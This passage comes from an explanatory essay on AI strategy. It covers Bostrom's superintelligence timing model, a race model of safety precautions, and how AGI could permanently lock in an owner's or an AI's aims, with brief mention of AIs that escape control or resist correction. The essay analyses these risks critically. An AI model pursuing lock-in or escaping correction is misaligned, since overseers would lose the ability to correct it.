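This holds for any *x* below about 97%, but that limit depends on the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

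His next model lets people wait while safety improves. It resembles the worked example, except that it counts each person's own death and not only the end of humanity. Rearranged, his formula says that people should wait until the risk of the launch has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (about 0.07%) and *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk halves every ten years, *k* is about 6.9% and the threshold is about 26%. A risk of 20% is already below this, so Bostrom's model recommends launching today, whereas the worked example recommended waiting 28 years. People could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree by decades, depending on whether they care more about the survival of humanity or of the people now alive.

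In Bostrom's analysis, it is usually better to wait longer for superintelligence if people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and better to go sooner if they expect life afterward to be much better. His most useful refinement is that, in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build a nearly finished system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers can study the system and use it to help them, so he expects safety to improve very fast for a year or so and then more slowly. He also thinks developers should let test results decide when the pause ends, instead of fixing a date.

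Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper's message as "we should go for it". Bostrom's position is more guarded. His preface to the forum version warns that he left out other important factors, including an analysis of how to minimise existential risk. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct.

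Even from that stance, the case for speed is weaker than the 97% figure makes it seem. Bostrom accepts that if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, it could make sense to wait as long as 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is. He also acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch, so people would have to settle a conflict of interests before they could agree on a date. And a developer who moves quickly towards advanced AI must still be able to pause before fully deploying it.

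A ban on AI research could go wrong in many ways. Bostrom mentions that it might push research into less careful countries or the military, require a powerful apparatus of control, or never end. He is more favourable to a leading company pausing and using its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause would end on its own when a rival caught up, but the leaders are only months ahead, so it would be short. He suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

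### When rivals race

Fear of losing can be enough to start a race. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argues that the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution *p* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Its AI works with probability *p*, and otherwise there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

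Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *p* × *e*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*p* = μ / (*en*)

or when *p* is 1, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know more. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

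| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capability. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is 1, the leader can take precautions only as large as its lead over the second team. If it is ahead by 0.1, it takes precautions of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. However, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

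With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, halving the enmity between them cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Reducing enmity is the clearest way human alignment could make the arrival of AI safer, and it doesn't require shared ultimate values. Each team only has to believe that it could live reasonably well if another won. A promise between the United States and China to share the benefits, as MacAskill and Moorhouse propose, would reduce enmity in this sense.

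The real race resembles the more dangerous cases in some ways, because the leading companies are close in capability and publish their AI systems' scores. But the model is very simple. In it, the race is a single event, a team can eliminate the risk by taking enough precautions, and every team knows how much risk it is taking. A team that underestimated the danger would take fewer precautions than the model predicts. Teams in the model also cannot make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to restrain themselves.

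Both openness and secrecy about AI research carry risks. Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that publishing code and research could make the race so close that a developer would lose it by using any safety method that caused a delay. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. He sees fewer drawbacks to openness about safety techniques and goals. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could provide this kind of openness if they reported on precautions without revealing how to build the models.

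### Early aims and lasting power

A race is most dangerous when the winner can stay ahead permanently. According to *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel uses the term lock-in for an extreme case in which a single AI-based authority, whose values never change, has the final say over the whole world.

No ruler has yet made their aims permanent, because dictators die and their heirs want different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence could make extreme kinds of lock-in technically feasible. An AI doesn't grow old, and its owners can preserve its aims exactly. Suppose they keep three copies of its instructions, compare them every day and correct any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of developing a fault on a given day, the chance that two fail on the same day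 is about three in a million. More copies would reduce it further. If AI systems also did the work of officials and soldiers, there would be no people in those jobs who could disobey.

Lock-in could be feasible and still be unlikely. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Engineers know how to preserve data, but nobody knows whether an institution could withstand every rival and surprise for billions of years. A much shorter lock-in could still be terrible, such as a century under a ruler nobody could remove.

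An AI can make its owner's power permanent or make its own early aims permanent, and these dangers call for different safeguards. Preventing the first requires limits on what any owner may do, which people can agree on without agreeing about much else. Preventing the second requires an AI that people can correct when they change their minds. Agreement on values alone doesn't ensure that an AI can be corrected, because people who agreed completely might make a shared mistake permanent.

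In his 2014 book, Bostrom was more hopeful about early aims. He thought a superintelligence with basically sound foundations would gradually repair its own faults, so its makers would only need to get those foundations roughly right. This could be true of an AI whose goal is to find out what people would want on reflection, but not of the river fund's planner, which would find no fault to repair.

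### Which failures each order makes likelier

The four orders of arrival leave people exposed to different failures.

| Order of arrival | Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|---|
| People align first | A reckless race, or one group imposing its aims | A catastrophe or preventable deaths during the wait, or a shared mistake that becomes permanent |
| AI first, with a working method of AI alignment | An AI that escapes control, or a later disaster that AI could prevent | A first owner who keeps power, or early aims that outlast people's support for them |
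| AI first, without a working method of AI alignment | Harm from a long wait | An AI that nobody can correct, after a race in which safety came last |
| Both develop together | A single mistake that ends everything | A careless rival that gets ahead, or institutions that slowly stop serving people |

If people reach agreement before building advanced AI, the risk from waiting depends on how much agreement they insist on. An agreement between governments to pause AI development and inspect each other could make a race much less dangerous and might take only a few years. Agreement on ultimate values could take generations, and the background risk would add up the whole time. Either way, people would also have to use the delay to work on AI alignment.

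If advanced AI arrives before people agree on values, and there is a working method for aligning it, the main danger comes from its owner. This order is therefore much safer if limits on owners are in place before the AI arrives.

Building AI without a way to align it makes little sense unless the risk is small or the alternatives are dire. Someone who is about to die and cares only about people alive today might still choose it. A child who expects to live another 80 years, or anyone who cares about future generations, has far more to lose.

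Joint development works best if AI arrives gradually and people can undo each step. But if one water district's AI suddenly became much more capable than the rest, the river's users would face the same transition as everyone else, and they would have only the rules they had finished writing by then.
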